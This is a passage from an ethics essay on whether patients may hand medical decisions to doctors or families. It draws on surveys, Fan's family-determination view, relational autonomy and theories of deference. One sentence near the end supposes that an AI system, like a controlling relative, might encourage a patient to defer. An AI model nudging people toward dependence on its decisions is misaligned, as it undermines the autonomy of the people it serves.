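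Much of this difficulty goes away if she can revoke the contract whenever she is well, and if someone asks her after each episode whether she wants to keep it. She would then have had a chance to voice a changed view about side effects when nobody could mistake it for mania. The reviews would also meet Kuflik's requirement, because she would be overseeing the arrangement between episodes. It also helps if the contract names particular signs and a particular treatment, and sets a date when the psychiatrist's authority ends.

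Even with those limits, overriding her while she is competent means acting against her present will. Someone who holds that the right to decide is inalienable can accept this only by treating a short renunciation as different from a permanent one. Feinberg allows this distinction but sets no maximum length. A two-week stay that she has approved after each of her last three episodes seems defensible. A form that let a psychiatrist treat her for a year, based on signs that only he assessed, would come much closer to the contract that Mill rejected.

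The man of 68 might want something similar. He knows that he panics in hospitals, so he might tell his urologist to operate even if he says no on the morning of the surgery. His case for binding himself is weaker than the woman's. He has no history of refusing operations and regretting it, fear does not usually take away capacity, and nobody can undo the surgery if his refusal turns out to have been sincere. He could make the less drastic request that, if he refuses, the urologist sit down with him, remind him why he wanted the operation, and wait an hour before she sends him home. He would then consider his earlier reasons again but could still say no.

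## The view that the family is the proper decision-maker

The 68-year-old man may give up the right to decide about his treatment only if that right is his. On one view, it belongs to his family as a whole, so he could not hand the decision to his urologist on his own. On another view, families have nearly as large a role in medical decisions, but the patient has the final authority. People often confuse the two views, partly because the best-known evidence fits both.

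### What older Americans thought

*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) reports a survey of 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, and whether the doctor should say the patient would probably die. They also asked who should mainly decide, if the patient became very ill, whether to use machines that could prolong life for a little while but might be uncomfortable.

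| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient that death is likely | The patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |

Among Korean Americans, 57% wanted the family to decide about life support, as did 45% of Mexican Americans. In every group, at least 90% thought the doctor should tell the family the truth, so the groups' only disagreement about disclosure was whether the patient should be told too. Ethnicity predicted people's answers better than education, income or religion did.

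The life-support question didn't specify whether the patient could still make decisions. Someone who pictured an unconscious patient might choose the family for the same reason that most patients in the HELP and SUPPORT studies did. This omission wouldn't explain the gap between the groups unless the groups pictured different patients, but it makes 57% a poor estimate of how many Korean Americans would let a family decide for a competent person.

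Blackhall and colleagues also found that Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with "Anglos" were more likely to want the patient to hear the diagnosis (83% against 60%). They suggest that such people come to share the patient autonomy model, but their figures support this only for hearing the diagnosis. When asked who should decide about life support, 36% of this group chose the patient, against 42% of the other Mexican Americans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can come to believe that patients should hear the truth and still think that families should decide.

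American doctors' attitudes to truth-telling had also changed quickly. In a 1961 survey that Blackhall and colleagues cite, 90% did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% made it their policy to tell them.

### When speaking of a bad outcome does harm

Health Progress' *Trends and Ideas* (1995) summarises Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes's interviews with 34 Navajo people, eight of them healthcare providers, about discussing bad news. In traditional Navajo belief, thought and language shape reality, and healing requires people to think and talk positively. An advance directive, which sets out what should happen if a patient can no longer decide, requires discussing exactly what might go wrong. Of the 22 people asked about advance directives, only three found the idea somewhat acceptable. Ten would not discuss it because they thought it too dangerous.

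If hearing about bad outcomes can harm patients, a urologist who reads out the risks of surgery may be harming the patient she means to respect. That is a reason not to tell patients about bad outcomes, but it doesn't show that families should decide for them. A Navajo patient might refuse to hear about death and still want to choose between two treatments.

Later experience on the Navajo Reservation suggests that much depends on how staff raise the subject. At first, only 4% of patients in a programme for elders at Fort Defiance, Arizona, agreed to sign a medical power of attorney, which names the person who will decide if the patient can't. Only 1% agreed to other advance directives. The staff then asked Navajo social workers to find culturally acceptable words for these conversations. By 2009–10, 89% of patients at the programme's assessment clinic had completed a power of attorney and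 85% another directive, according to the National Association of Chronic Disease Directors' *Moving Beyond Paradigm Paralysis*. These are the programme's own figures, and patients who came to the clinic may have been unusually willing. Still, Tim Domer, a doctor there, thought the biggest obstacle had been the staff's reluctance.

### Fan on family-determination

The philosopher Ruiping Fan argues in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997) that Western and East Asian ethics have two conflicting principles of autonomy, rather than one principle applied in different ways. The Western principle gives a competent patient final authority over his treatment, while the East Asian principle gives it to the family, which includes the patient.

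Fan connects this with two deeper disagreements. He says that on the Western principle, what is good for a person depends on that person's own desires and values, whereas the East Asian principle assumes an objective good that doesn't depend on them. The Western principle also promotes independence, while the East Asian one promotes "harmonious dependence". *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders* (2025) quotes another passage, in which Fan says that the good of a family is more than the good of each of its members. A treatment that suits the man of 68 might therefore still be the wrong choice for his family.

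In *Family-Based Consent and Motivation for Cadaveric Organ Donation in China* (2019), Fan and Wang give a further reason for involving relatives. They say that in Confucian culture a person's body belongs both to him and to his family, because he received it as a gift from his ancestors, especially his parents. In *Truth telling in medicine* (2004), Fan and Benfu Li try to justify doctors who hide the truth, and even lie, to achieve what the family thinks is best for the patient. By this reasoning, the urologist treating the man of 68 might be right to call his cancer an inflammation if his wife and daughter asked her to.

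Even if what is good for the man is objective, that does not by itself give his family authority. If his good doesn't depend on his own wishes, it doesn't depend on his daughter's either, and the decision should go to whoever understands that good best, who could be his doctor. The gift of his body also doesn't explain why his wife, who did not give it to him, should have a say. Fan's more promising argument is that deciding together is part of a good family life, so a man who decides alone misses something valuable even if he chooses well. But this argument counts against deceiving him, because relatives who decide without his knowledge are not deciding with him.

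Fan's view does not let relatives do whatever they like. Fan and Wang discuss adult children who refuse to carry out a parent's wish to donate organs because they think filial piety, the virtue of honouring one's parents, requires keeping the body intact. They say such children misunderstand filial piety, and that a virtuous child would follow the parent's wish. Here the children's virtue protects the parent. In *A Confucian View of Informed Consent and the Issue of Vaccination*, Fan says that Confucian morality is based on virtue and not on individual rights. The obvious worry is that patients most need rights when their relatives aren't virtuous.

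### Relational autonomy

Theories of *relational autonomy* hold that people develop and exercise self-determination through relationships with others. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection by the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, brought several of these theories together. On such a view, the man of 68 doesn't become less autonomous when he asks his wife what she thinks. She has helped shape what he cares about, and talking to her may be how he finds out what he wants.

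The bioethicist Anita Ho applies this idea to families in medicine. She argues that family members can strengthen a patient's ability to act on his own concerns, and that doctors should not assume a patient who defers to relatives is under undue pressure. But she thinks doctors should follow the patient's expressed wishes unless there is abuse or neglect.

Ho and Fan would both let the man's wife and daughter choose if he asked them to. If they want surgery and he wants surveillance, even after a long family discussion, Ho would let the man's choice prevail, while Fan would give the final authority to the family, of which the man is only one member. If he wants to know his test results and they want to hide them, Fan and Li would allow the urologist to deceive him in some cases. Anyone who leaves the final authority with the patient would find that hard to accept.

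The case for giving families a large role in East Asian medicine therefore doesn't depend on Fan's argument. The Japanese bioethicist Akira Akabayashi has defended a "family-facilitated" approach to informed consent, and *Autonomy in Japan* (2022) notes that he appealed to relational autonomy as well as to Beauchamp and Childress's principles. *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress’ Principle of Respect for Autonomy* argues that their principle is compatible with family-based decisions, once it is spelled out for particular circumstances. Fan could correctly answer that the family then gets its authority only from the patient, who can take it back. The two sides disagree about whether the family's authority should depend on the patient in this way.

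### Conflict within families

Giving the decision to the family is simplest when its members agree. Ozdemir, Jafar and colleagues (2019), in *Family dynamics in a multi-ethnic Asian society*, surveyed 151 kidney patients aged 65 or over in Singapore, each with a caregiver, usually a spouse or child. Although 38% of the patients wanted to make final decisions alone, only 27% said they did. Another 17% wanted their family alone to decide, but only 5% said it did.

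The researchers then gave each patient and caregiver nine imaginary choices between treatments for kidney failure, which differed in survival, quality of life and cost. The two chose separately, then discussed any answers that differed. Of the pairs, 44% disagreed on at least three choices. Caregivers chose dialysis more often than patients did (26% of the time against 19%). After discussion, the patient's choice prevailed in 50% of the disagreements and the caregiver's in 32%. In the other 18%, they could not agree.

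Fan could reply that relatives often start out disagreeing, and that discussion is how a family reaches a shared view. Most of these pairs' disagreements did end in a joint choice. But when a family can't agree, someone's view has to prevail, and saying that the family should decide doesn't settle whose. The study also gives a reason to doubt that the best argument always wins. The 10% of patients who had a job were more likely to get their way, and the researchers suggest this was because they were less likely to depend on relatives for money.

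### Pressure on women and old people

That result illustrates the common objection that family authority favours relatives who already have power. *Asian Bioethics in the 21st Century* calls "family paternalism" the biggest obstacle to self-determination in decisions about dying in Taiwan, where doctors traditionally gave the orders. *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy"), by a member of a Taiwanese hospital ethics committee, finds value in including the family in the idea of autonomy. But the author worries that Fan's approach reinforces a choice between patient and family, and could leave patients exposed to harmful pressure from patriarchal families.

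Surveys can't easily detect pressure to leave decisions to others. Shamieh, Alarjeh and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, found that men were more likely than women to want an active role in decisions, even after allowing for education and religion. A woman who told them she would rather leave the decision to others might have meant it, or might have learned long ago that others expected her to.

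Defenders of family involvement can reply that patients themselves often care about their relatives' interests. A woman who refuses an expensive treatment to protect her children's savings may be acting on what matters most to her. *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!* (2021) discusses a patient whose relative seemed to dominate her decisions. It accepts that many people weigh their families' preferences when they choose, and describes how clinicians can assess whether such influence has become excessive. One simple check is to speak to the patient alone.

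This reply works better for relational autonomy than for Fan. If the woman has the final authority, her doctor has an obvious reason to find out whether she really agrees with her family. But if the family has that authority, her private disagreement may not change what the doctor should do.

Secrecy can also damage the family harmony it is supposed to protect. *Bioethics Journal Club Truth telling* (2017), a set of teaching slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), lists as one harm that relatives withdraw emotionally from the patient because keeping the secret is such a burden. A frightened patient may then not understand why his daughter has stopped talking to him about anything important.

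### Judging patients by their ethnicity

Of the Korean Americans surveyed in Los Angeles, 28% thought the patient should decide about life support. A doctor who learns that Korean Americans generally favour family decisions might stop asking such patients what they want. Answers also varied with age and education. Only 25% of those aged 81 or over wanted the patient to hear the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger respondents. Among the better educated, 32% wanted the patient to decide, compared with 19% of the others.

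In the Jordanian survey of 200 patients with advanced cancer, 40.5% preferred a passive role, but only 7.5% wanted their family to decide. Most of the passive patients wanted their doctor to decide. A doctor could easily misread this preference and turn to their relatives instead, against the patients' wishes.

Relatives may also be wrong about what patients want to hear. Tilly, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Kusankha Pamodzi*, describe Malawi's culture as patriarchal and family-oriented, and say families there often hide how serious a cancer is. Of the 50 Malawian cancer patients they surveyed, 94% wanted the medical team to tell them how likely treatment was to cure them or whether their lives were at risk. The survey covered only how patients wanted to divide decisions with their doctor, so it doesn't show how many wanted their family to decide. *Discussing personalized prognosis in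 amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2020) describes a similar mismatch among immigrants in Western countries. It reports that non-Western patients' families more often want to shield them from their prognosis, but finds no clear evidence that the patients themselves want to discuss it less than Western patients do.

Some patients want to keep a relative out of the decision. Stanford's *Advance Directives* describes a survey of 50 older American Indians in urban California, only one of whom had written an advance directive. He wrote it to make sure a certain relative had no say.

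Fan might answer that these surveys show what patients want, not who has the right to decide. That is fair, and the surveys from Jordan and Malawi don't test a claim about Confucian ethics. But he presents family-determination as the principle of a particular culture. A Korean American woman who wants to decide for herself belongs to her culture as much as her son does, and people within a culture disagree about who should decide.

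### Offering the truth

In "Offering Truth" (1993), the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman discussed families who ask a doctor not to tell a patient that he has cancer. He recommended that the doctor ask the patient what he already understands, how much more he wants to know, and whether he wants to make the decisions himself or leave them to someone else. She should neither force the diagnosis on him nor promise to hide it. If he asks her to talk to his son instead, she should do so.

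Blackhall and colleagues cite Freedman and recommend the same kind of questions. In *Questioning Our Principles*, the anthropologists Sargent and Smith-Morris regard individualistic autonomy as a Euro-American value that doctors can't ethically apply everywhere, but they too would ask patients who should decide. To do this, they would adapt the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman's method of asking patients how they understand their illness.

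A patient whose doctor suddenly asks how much he wants to know will probably guess that the news is bad. Doctors can reduce this problem by asking every patient before any tests. They can also ask indirectly. According to the National Association of Chronic Disease Directors, staff at a home care agency in the Pueblo of Zuni, New Mexico, often begin by asking how the patient thinks something should be handled "if this happened to someone". Indirect questions would also suit a patient who fears the effects of talking about his own death.

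Freedman's method doesn't settle the dispute with Fan, because it assumes that the patient has the authority to choose who decides. If the family's authority doesn't come from the patient, the doctor has no more reason to ask his permission than his daughter's. Blackhall and colleagues say openly that letting patients choose a family-centred style broadens the commitment to individual autonomy rather than abandoning it.

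But in practice Freedman's method changes very little for families who are right about what the patient wants. If he would rather not know and wants his son to decide, he can say so, and the son decides. The two views conflict only when he says he wants to know or to choose for himself. Fan would then have to explain why relatives may overrule a competent man who has just asked them not to, and their shared culture isn't a sufficient reason. Freedman's method is therefore fair to people who want their families to decide, though it rejects the claim that families may decide against a patient's will.

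### The family's role in law and practice

Fan and Tao compare consent in the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China. They find some place for family authority in all three but think the differences far outweigh the similarities. The written law in mainland China is closer to the Western principle than Fan's account might suggest. Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since 2021, requires doctors to explain surgery and its risks to the patient and get the patient's explicit consent. Doctors ask close relatives instead when explaining it to the patient is impossible or "inappropriate". A doctor who thinks bad news would harm a competent patient can use the second exception to go to the family.

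In practice, families often have the main say. *Who defines good and bad?* (2026) reports that in major decisions about cancer treatment, Chinese families tend to make the final decision collectively and absorb the patient's wishes into it. Relatives also have a formal role in organ donation. According to Fan and Wang, they may decide for someone who died without expressing a clear wish, and anyone who wants to register as a donor must first get their consent.

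South Korea's law on life-sustaining treatment, in force since 2018, gives relatives a more limited role. If a dying patient can no longer express his wishes and never recorded them, two relatives can testify to what he consistently wanted. If nobody knows what he wanted, his close family can agree unanimously to stop treatment. They cannot make that decision for him while he can speak for himself.

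Taiwan involves relatives earlier. Its Patient Right to Autonomy Act, which took effect in 2019, lets people refuse life-sustaining treatment in advance, but normally requires at least one close relative to attend a consultation first. *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* lists respect for patient autonomy among the Act's three main aims, along with a good death and better relations between doctors and patients. The relative hears the discussion and can argue, but the person who signs decides, so the Act is much closer to relational autonomy than to family-determination.

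Hong Kong's rules leave less room for a patient who wants her family to decide. CUHK's *Family requests to withhold the truth from patient* describes a woman who needed surgery to remove a mass, preferred not to know her diagnosis and left all decisions to her son. The surgeon refused to operate without her own consent, and asked what would happen when she woke up with a large incision in her abdomen. Under the accompanying guidance, doctors may withhold information out of respect for a patient but should not lie to her. A competent patient must consent to treatment herself, after a proper explanation, and cannot delegate the decision to her family. If her doctor had asked Freedman's questions, the woman could have named her son, but the surgeon could not have operated on his consent alone.

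## Can a person who always defers be autonomous?

Freedman's questions suit a patient who has thought about who should decide and has chosen her son. Suppose instead a patient has let her husband decide everything for thirty years, and looks at him whenever the doctor asks her something. She may really want him to decide. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who always wants another person to decide is governing her own life.

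### Hill's deferential wife

The standard example is the deferential wife in Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1991), first published in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. Her husband doesn't give way on other matters in return. She seldom develops aims or convictions of her own, and ranks any she has below his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

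Hill found her puzzling because something seems morally wrong with her attitude, but if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. He thinks the fault is servility. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, a later essay included in his 1991 book, he returns to the example and explains that a servile person may not know that she is other people's equal, or may know it but value it less than she should. He thinks servility breaches a duty to oneself, as Stark notes in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (1997).

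Hill objects to how the wife sees herself, not to how much she does for her husband. A woman who knew she was entitled to an equal say, and valued it, could still give up a job for her husband's sake without being servile. Likewise, the man of 68 isn't servile if he lets his urologist choose because she knows more about prostate cancer, but he might be if he thought her convenience mattered more than his sex life.

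This is also why the wife's consent doesn't remove the fault. If she doesn't know that she has a right to an equal say, she can hardly have waived that right. If she knows but thinks it is worth very little, her consent expresses the attitude Hill objects to, so her consent can't excuse it.

### Procedural accounts

A person can lack self-respect and still run her own life, however badly. On *procedural* accounts of autonomy, any way of life can be autonomous if the person reflects on it in the right way. Gerald Dworkin originally required people to identify with the desires they act on. A smoker who hates his craving doesn't identify with it. The deferential wife meets the requirement because she is glad that she wants to please her husband. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later replaced this requirement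 with the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. The wife could meet that condition too, if she were able to ask herself whether she is content to want what she wants.

Marilyn Friedman's account of autonomy is *content-neutral*, meaning it doesn't exclude any particular values or ways of life. She holds that people act autonomously when they act on wants they have reflected on and endorsed. The reflection needn't be deliberate or even conscious, and feelings can be part of it. Friedman applies this to a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. Friedman concedes that choices made under such pressure are less likely to show what someone really cares about, but thinks they sometimes do. The woman may even realise that staying will leave her with less autonomy later, but care more about her faith.

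Friedman adds that this woman only passes a threshold for autonomy, and is less autonomous than someone who rejects values that belittle autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with content-neutrality, because both may have reflected equally well.

Procedural theorists have good reasons for avoiding judgements about how people live. Rocha's *Commentary on Mackenzie and Poltera (2010) and Westlund (2009)* describes a worry that demanding conditions would make autonomy very rare, and perhaps confine it to philosophers who rationalise their everyday actions. Neutrality also protects patients, because a doctor who thinks a Jehovah's Witness is mistaken about blood can't conclude that the refusal isn't the patient's own.

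But a hypnotist could give someone both a desire to obey and a sense of wholeheartedly endorsing it, and a strict upbringing might do the same more slowly. John Christman therefore asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she considered how she came to have it. Paul Benson objects that this test misses the deepest conditioning. A woman taught from early childhood that wives should obey may look back on those lessons with gratitude.

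### Substantive accounts

On *substantive* accounts, autonomy depends on more than how a person reflects, and on the stronger versions some lives are not autonomous however people came to choose them. Natalie Stoljar defends a view of this kind. In her survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she uses Benson's example of an 18-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". The student spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. Because she takes it as fact that her worth depends on her appearance, thinking harder about her choices will probably lead her to endorse them again. Stoljar argues that procedural accounts can't explain why such choices seem not to be the student's own, because the problem is the false standard the student uses to assess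 them.

A patient who believes that only rude people question doctors is in a similar position. She might reflect for a week on whether to let the doctor decide and become more certain that she should.

Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's circumstances instead of her values. She thinks people are autonomous only if they have real power over the important parts of their lives. In her view, the deferential wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." Another of her examples is a woman living under the Taliban who can't support herself, has no legal custody of her children, and can't travel without a male relative. Oshana thinks this woman isn't autonomous even if she approves of her life. But she thinks a newly released prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous, because he now has control over his life.

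By this test, the man of 68 loses nothing by wanting his urologist to decide, as long as he can still stop her. He has real power over his treatment if he can dismiss her on the morning of the operation, but not if he has signed a contract that lets her ignore him.

Critics say these theories confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well. The objection is fair against theories that treat bad choices as non-autonomous, but less so against Oshana's, since she doesn't judge what people want. A different weakness of her account is that it doesn't distinguish between a woman who accepts her restrictive religion after thinking hard about it and a neighbour who has never thought about it.

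Garnett explains in *Ghost-Written Lives* why neither side can easily win. If autonomy is rule by one's deepest self, then deference can be autonomous, because a person's deepest self may be deferential. A theorist who defines autonomy differently, for example as having correct values, has to explain why lacking it is a failure of *self*-rule rather than some other misfortune.

### Westlund on being answerable

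Andrea Westlund developed a middle position in her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), and in a 2003 article with the same main title. She imagines a friend asking the deferential wife why she is moving to Minneapolis. In the replies quoted by Jackson's *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis* (2018), the wife says that the job is a great opportunity for her husband, that she is sure he has thought it through, and that "I just want him to have what he wants; that's all". Whatever the friend asks, the wife's answer is about her husband. Westlund calls this *deep* deference. Jackson contrasts it with the deference of a woman who always follows her mother's advice for a reason of her own, which is that her mother is wise and loves her.

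For Westlund, deference is autonomous if the person holds herself answerable for it, meaning she thinks she owes a response to people who fairly ask her to justify it. *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (Westlund 2011) distinguishes answerability from being good at arguing. A deeply deferential person may argue well but hear every challenge as addressed through her to somebody else. To be answerable, she only has to take the challenge as hers to meet and be open to finding that she can't, even if she argues badly and loses. She can be answerable even if nobody ever challenges her.

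On Westlund's view, a person can be autonomous in any way of life. If two women accept the same subordinate role in a fundamentalist community, but only one is prepared to respond to criticism of it, she alone is autonomous.

In *Answerability* (2018), Stoljar objects that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. On this view, the student who worries about her looks could defend her beauty routine with great confidence and still not be autonomous. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, argues that Westlund assumes more than she admits, because a person can't hold herself answerable unless she thinks she is competent and worthy to answer. Westlund accepts that severe self-doubt could destroy autonomy, but she doesn't require any particular opinion of oneself because human psychology is too varied. She adds that too much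 confidence can also damage autonomy by closing a person to criticism.

### A monk, a soldier, a wife and a patient

Suppose a monk has vowed to obey his abbot, who sends him to a distant monastery while his father is dying. His sister asks how he could go. He passes Westlund's test if he says that he obeys to try to overcome his selfishness, that this order was the hardest he has had, and that he isn't certain he was right. A second monk under the same vow fails the test if he answers "The abbot wished it", even when asked why he obeys the abbot at all. If the first monk had also promised never to reconsider his vow, which Kuflik thinks nobody should do, it would be hard to see how he could still be open to his sister's criticism.

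Garnett describes a soldier who has always dreamed of serving her country. She enlists during a war and goes to a combat zone, where the army shoots deserters. She can explain why she joined and why armies need obedience, so her commitment is autonomous by Westlund's test. But she can't leave, and other people decide where she sleeps and whether she risks her life. Garnett calls her "autonomously nonautonomous", because she freely chose a life in which she has little freedom. This seems right, and it shows that Westlund's test leaves out control, since a person can be fully answerable for an arrangement that gives her almost none.

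The deferential wife fails the test if all her answers lead back to her husband. She could pass it by telling a friend that she believes wives should follow their husbands, that she knows how this sounds, and that she has seen it go wrong for her sister but still thinks it is right. Garnett would say that she has autonomously chosen her marriage but lacks autonomy within it, because she treats whatever her husband wants as a weighty reason to act. A robbery victim treats the robber's demands the same way, but only because he is threatened. Garnett compares a life like hers to a ghost-written book, since the wife writes it but someone else decides the plot.

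The man of 68 passes Westlund's test easily, because he can say that his urologist has seen many men through all three treatments and that he would torment himself if he chose badly. Garnett would also distinguish him from the wife. Garnett imagines a patient whose doctor recommends one medicine. When she leaves the room, the patient sees an email on her screen showing that she has a grudge against him, wants that medicine to harm him, and thinks a different one would be best. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take the one she thinks is best, because he was following her judgement about his health and not her wishes.

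People usually defer to their doctors for the reason Raz gives for accepting authority, which is that someone else is likelier to judge well. Suppose instead that the urologist tells the man surveillance would be best for him, but that she would love to practise a new surgical technique. If he agrees to surgery just because she wants it, he is deferring as the wife does. Garnett doesn't claim that deferring to someone's judgement is always harmless. For example, a man who asked his urologist whether he minds being impotent would be relying on her for something he should know better than she does.

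Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the rival theories describe different parts of autonomy. The first is having real opportunities to act on one's decisions, which the soldier lacks. The second is having the skills and capacities to make decisions, which illness can weaken. The third is regarding oneself as entitled to decide, which Hill's wife may never have done. Simply calling someone autonomous or not can therefore hide which part they lack and what would help them.

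### Adaptive preferences

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. In Jon Elster's version of the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them after all. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*. He thinks it forms unconsciously, to spare the fox the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, so it differs from a preference that changes because the fox learns the grapes are sour. Other writers use the term for wants that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor working woman in India, who thought her husband's violence was "just something women have to put up with".

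A wish to leave decisions to doctors could form in the same way. In Arora and McHorney's survey, patients who hadn't finished school were much less likely than graduates to want an active role. Some may have judged, correctly, that the doctor knew more. Others may have asked questions for years, got short answers and stopped wanting to ask. Both kinds of patient would have agreed with the same statement on the questionnaire, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart.

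Theorists disagree about whether adaptive preferences can be autonomous. Friedman and Westlund think they can, if the person has endorsed them or will answer for them. Serene Khader also thinks they can be. A lack of options doesn't by itself discredit a preference. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted to a limit, but nobody would tell him he doesn't really love it.

A better way to test a preference for deferring is to give the person a real chance to choose. A doctor can offer the patient a long appointment, explain the options plainly and give her time to think. If she starts asking questions and then wants to choose, her earlier preference probably depended on not having had that chance. If she still says "you decide", that is some evidence that she means it, but not proof, because one good appointment may not undo decades of habit.

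### Fear, exhaustion and low status

Sarah Buss has a simpler test. She assumes that people are autonomous unless an affliction such as intense pain, fear, fatigue or depression is severe enough to distort their reasoning. Many patients who say "you decide" are frightened or tired, so by this test their autonomy depends on whether the fear or tiredness is distorting their reasoning.

Tiredness can be someone's *reason* for deferring. Agnes de Mille wanted to save her strength for surviving, a sensible choice in her condition. Tiredness can also cause a wish to defer that the person wouldn't otherwise have and can't explain. A man who hasn't slept for four days might answer any question with "you decide" just to end the conversation. If he says it again after two nights' sleep, exhaustion is less likely to be the cause.

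Fear is similar. A man who knows he panics has a good reason to let someone calmer choose. It is more worrying if he could describe all three treatments last week and now can't remember them, or if his wish to hand over the decision comes and goes with his pain. The urologist can treat the pain, postpone the decision if his cancer allows it, and ask again.

Low status is harder to detect because it doesn't wear off. Benson describes a passionate, excitable woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the science he appeals to, so she gradually loses confidence in her judgement, although she can still reason perfectly well. Carolyn McLeod thinks that autonomy requires *justified self-trust*, which means trusting one's own competence, but only as far as the facts warrant. The man of 68 is right to distrust his knowledge of radiotherapy, but a woman who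 says that she is too stupid to know whether she would mind incontinence is wrong to distrust herself about that.

Garnett suggests looking for a pattern over time, since deference can be hidden, even from the person who defers. If a woman always finds good reasons for whatever her husband wants, and the reasons change when he changes his mind, she is probably following his wishes. A doctor who sees her only twice will struggle to notice this. But he can ask what she hopes for before her husband gives his view, and ask her again in private. He can also find out whether whoever or whatever would decide for her has encouraged her to defer, as a controlling relative or an AI system might.

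None of these signs is conclusive. A patient may be frightened, poor and used to obeying, and still be right that her doctor will choose better than she would.

### Whether to make her decide

If a doctor concludes that a patient's wish to defer isn't autonomous, refusing it and making her choose is unlikely to solve the problem. If fear has distorted her reasoning so badly that she can't validly hand over the decision, it has probably distorted her reasoning about surgery too, and forcing her to pick a treatment would replace one unreliable choice with another. And if she has lost the capacity to decide, someone else will have to decide for her, which is what she asked for.

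When a woman defers because of her low status, insisting that she choose may achieve very little, since she can ask her husband in the corridor and come back with his answer. Jackson similarly argues that urging Westlund's deeply deferential people to take responsibility for decisions they don't see as theirs is like telling them to imagine a colour they have never seen. Garnett adds that a person who wants someone else to direct her life lacks full authorship of it either way. If she gets her wish, the other person directs it, and if she doesn't, she has to live a life she doesn't want.

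Overriding people's wishes for the sake of their autonomy can also harm them. An essay in The Philosopher discusses poor girls who leave school early, often because of violence there or because marriage offers more economic security. Some programmes ignored these reasons and denied the girls small loans and other help because they had left school, which made their position worse.

Some philosophers think it disrespectful even to call such people non-autonomous. Stoljar disagrees, and *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries 2025) defends accounts like Oshana's against the charge that they are especially prone to paternalism. Stoljar seems right that judging that someone lacks autonomy differs from deciding to interfere. Oshana can say that the woman under the Taliban lacks control over her life and conclude that the law should change, without telling her what to want. Garnett similarly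 concludes that the deferential wife's choice of marriage may deserve the same respect as other autonomous choices, but that it is still wrong to raise daughters to defer to men.

Whether a person who always defers is autonomous can matter for consent. Garnett considers a woman who replies "Ask my husband" when researchers invite her to join a complex medical study, and says her reply raises the question of whether she can validly consent. The researchers can leave her out, usually with little harm to her. A doctor treating her for cancer can't do that, because she could go without treatment if he refused to act until she chose for herself. He can see her alone, tell her that she is allowed to have a view, ask what she would find hardest to live with, and give her time.

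If she then calmly repeats that she wants her husband to decide, the doctor has little basis for pressing her further. Rebecca Walker, who thinks that medical ethics relies on too thin an idea of autonomy, concedes that the better ideas don't suit doctors' practical needs. No clinic could test every patient for deep deference or trace the history of her desires. Treating every wish to defer as a symptom can itself undermine autonomy. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* (2018), Westlund argues that people must be able to share authority over their own choices with others, and that their autonomy suffers when others fail to recognise their attempts to do so. A urologist who never believed patients when they said "you decide" would be ignoring a decision they had made for themselves.

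## Are people better off when someone else decides?

A urologist who believes a patient when he says "you decide" respects what he wants now, but he may regret it later. She has reason to encourage him to choose if patients who leave decisions to others usually end up worse off, and to offer to choose for him if they usually end up better off.

Being better off could mean getting a more suitable treatment, feeling less guilt and regret, or being happier with one's care. The most relevant studies measured feelings and satisfaction, so they don't show who picks the better treatment. Chicago inpatients who wanted a say stayed in hospital slightly longer, but a longer stay can be good or bad for a patient, so this doesn't show who chooses better either.

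### Parents whose babies died

In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) compared American and French parents whose newborns had died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. Parents made that decision in the American units, while doctors made it in the French units and assumed the parents' consent. The researchers used nine American and ten French interviews from a larger study of such units, in which interviewers contacted these parents two to three months after the death.

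The American parents often blamed themselves. Sharon, who had lost one of her twins, said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." Bridget kept asking herself "what if", and thought her son would still be alive if the ventilator had stayed on. None of the French parents expressed guilt. Nora said she had never blamed herself, because she hadn't decided to end her son's life. The French parents also often described the doctors' decision as a way to end their babies' suffering, while the American parents seemed to find little comfort in their own decisions.

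But parents in both groups had mixed feelings about their role. Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in treatment decisions, though they wished they hadn't had to make this one. Bridget was also angry that staff had operated on her son without asking her. In France, Denise preferred the doctors to decide but thought they shouldn't be the only ones to say when to stop. Corinne was upset that the doctors had left her out, but said she might have accepted their proposal anyway. Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening.

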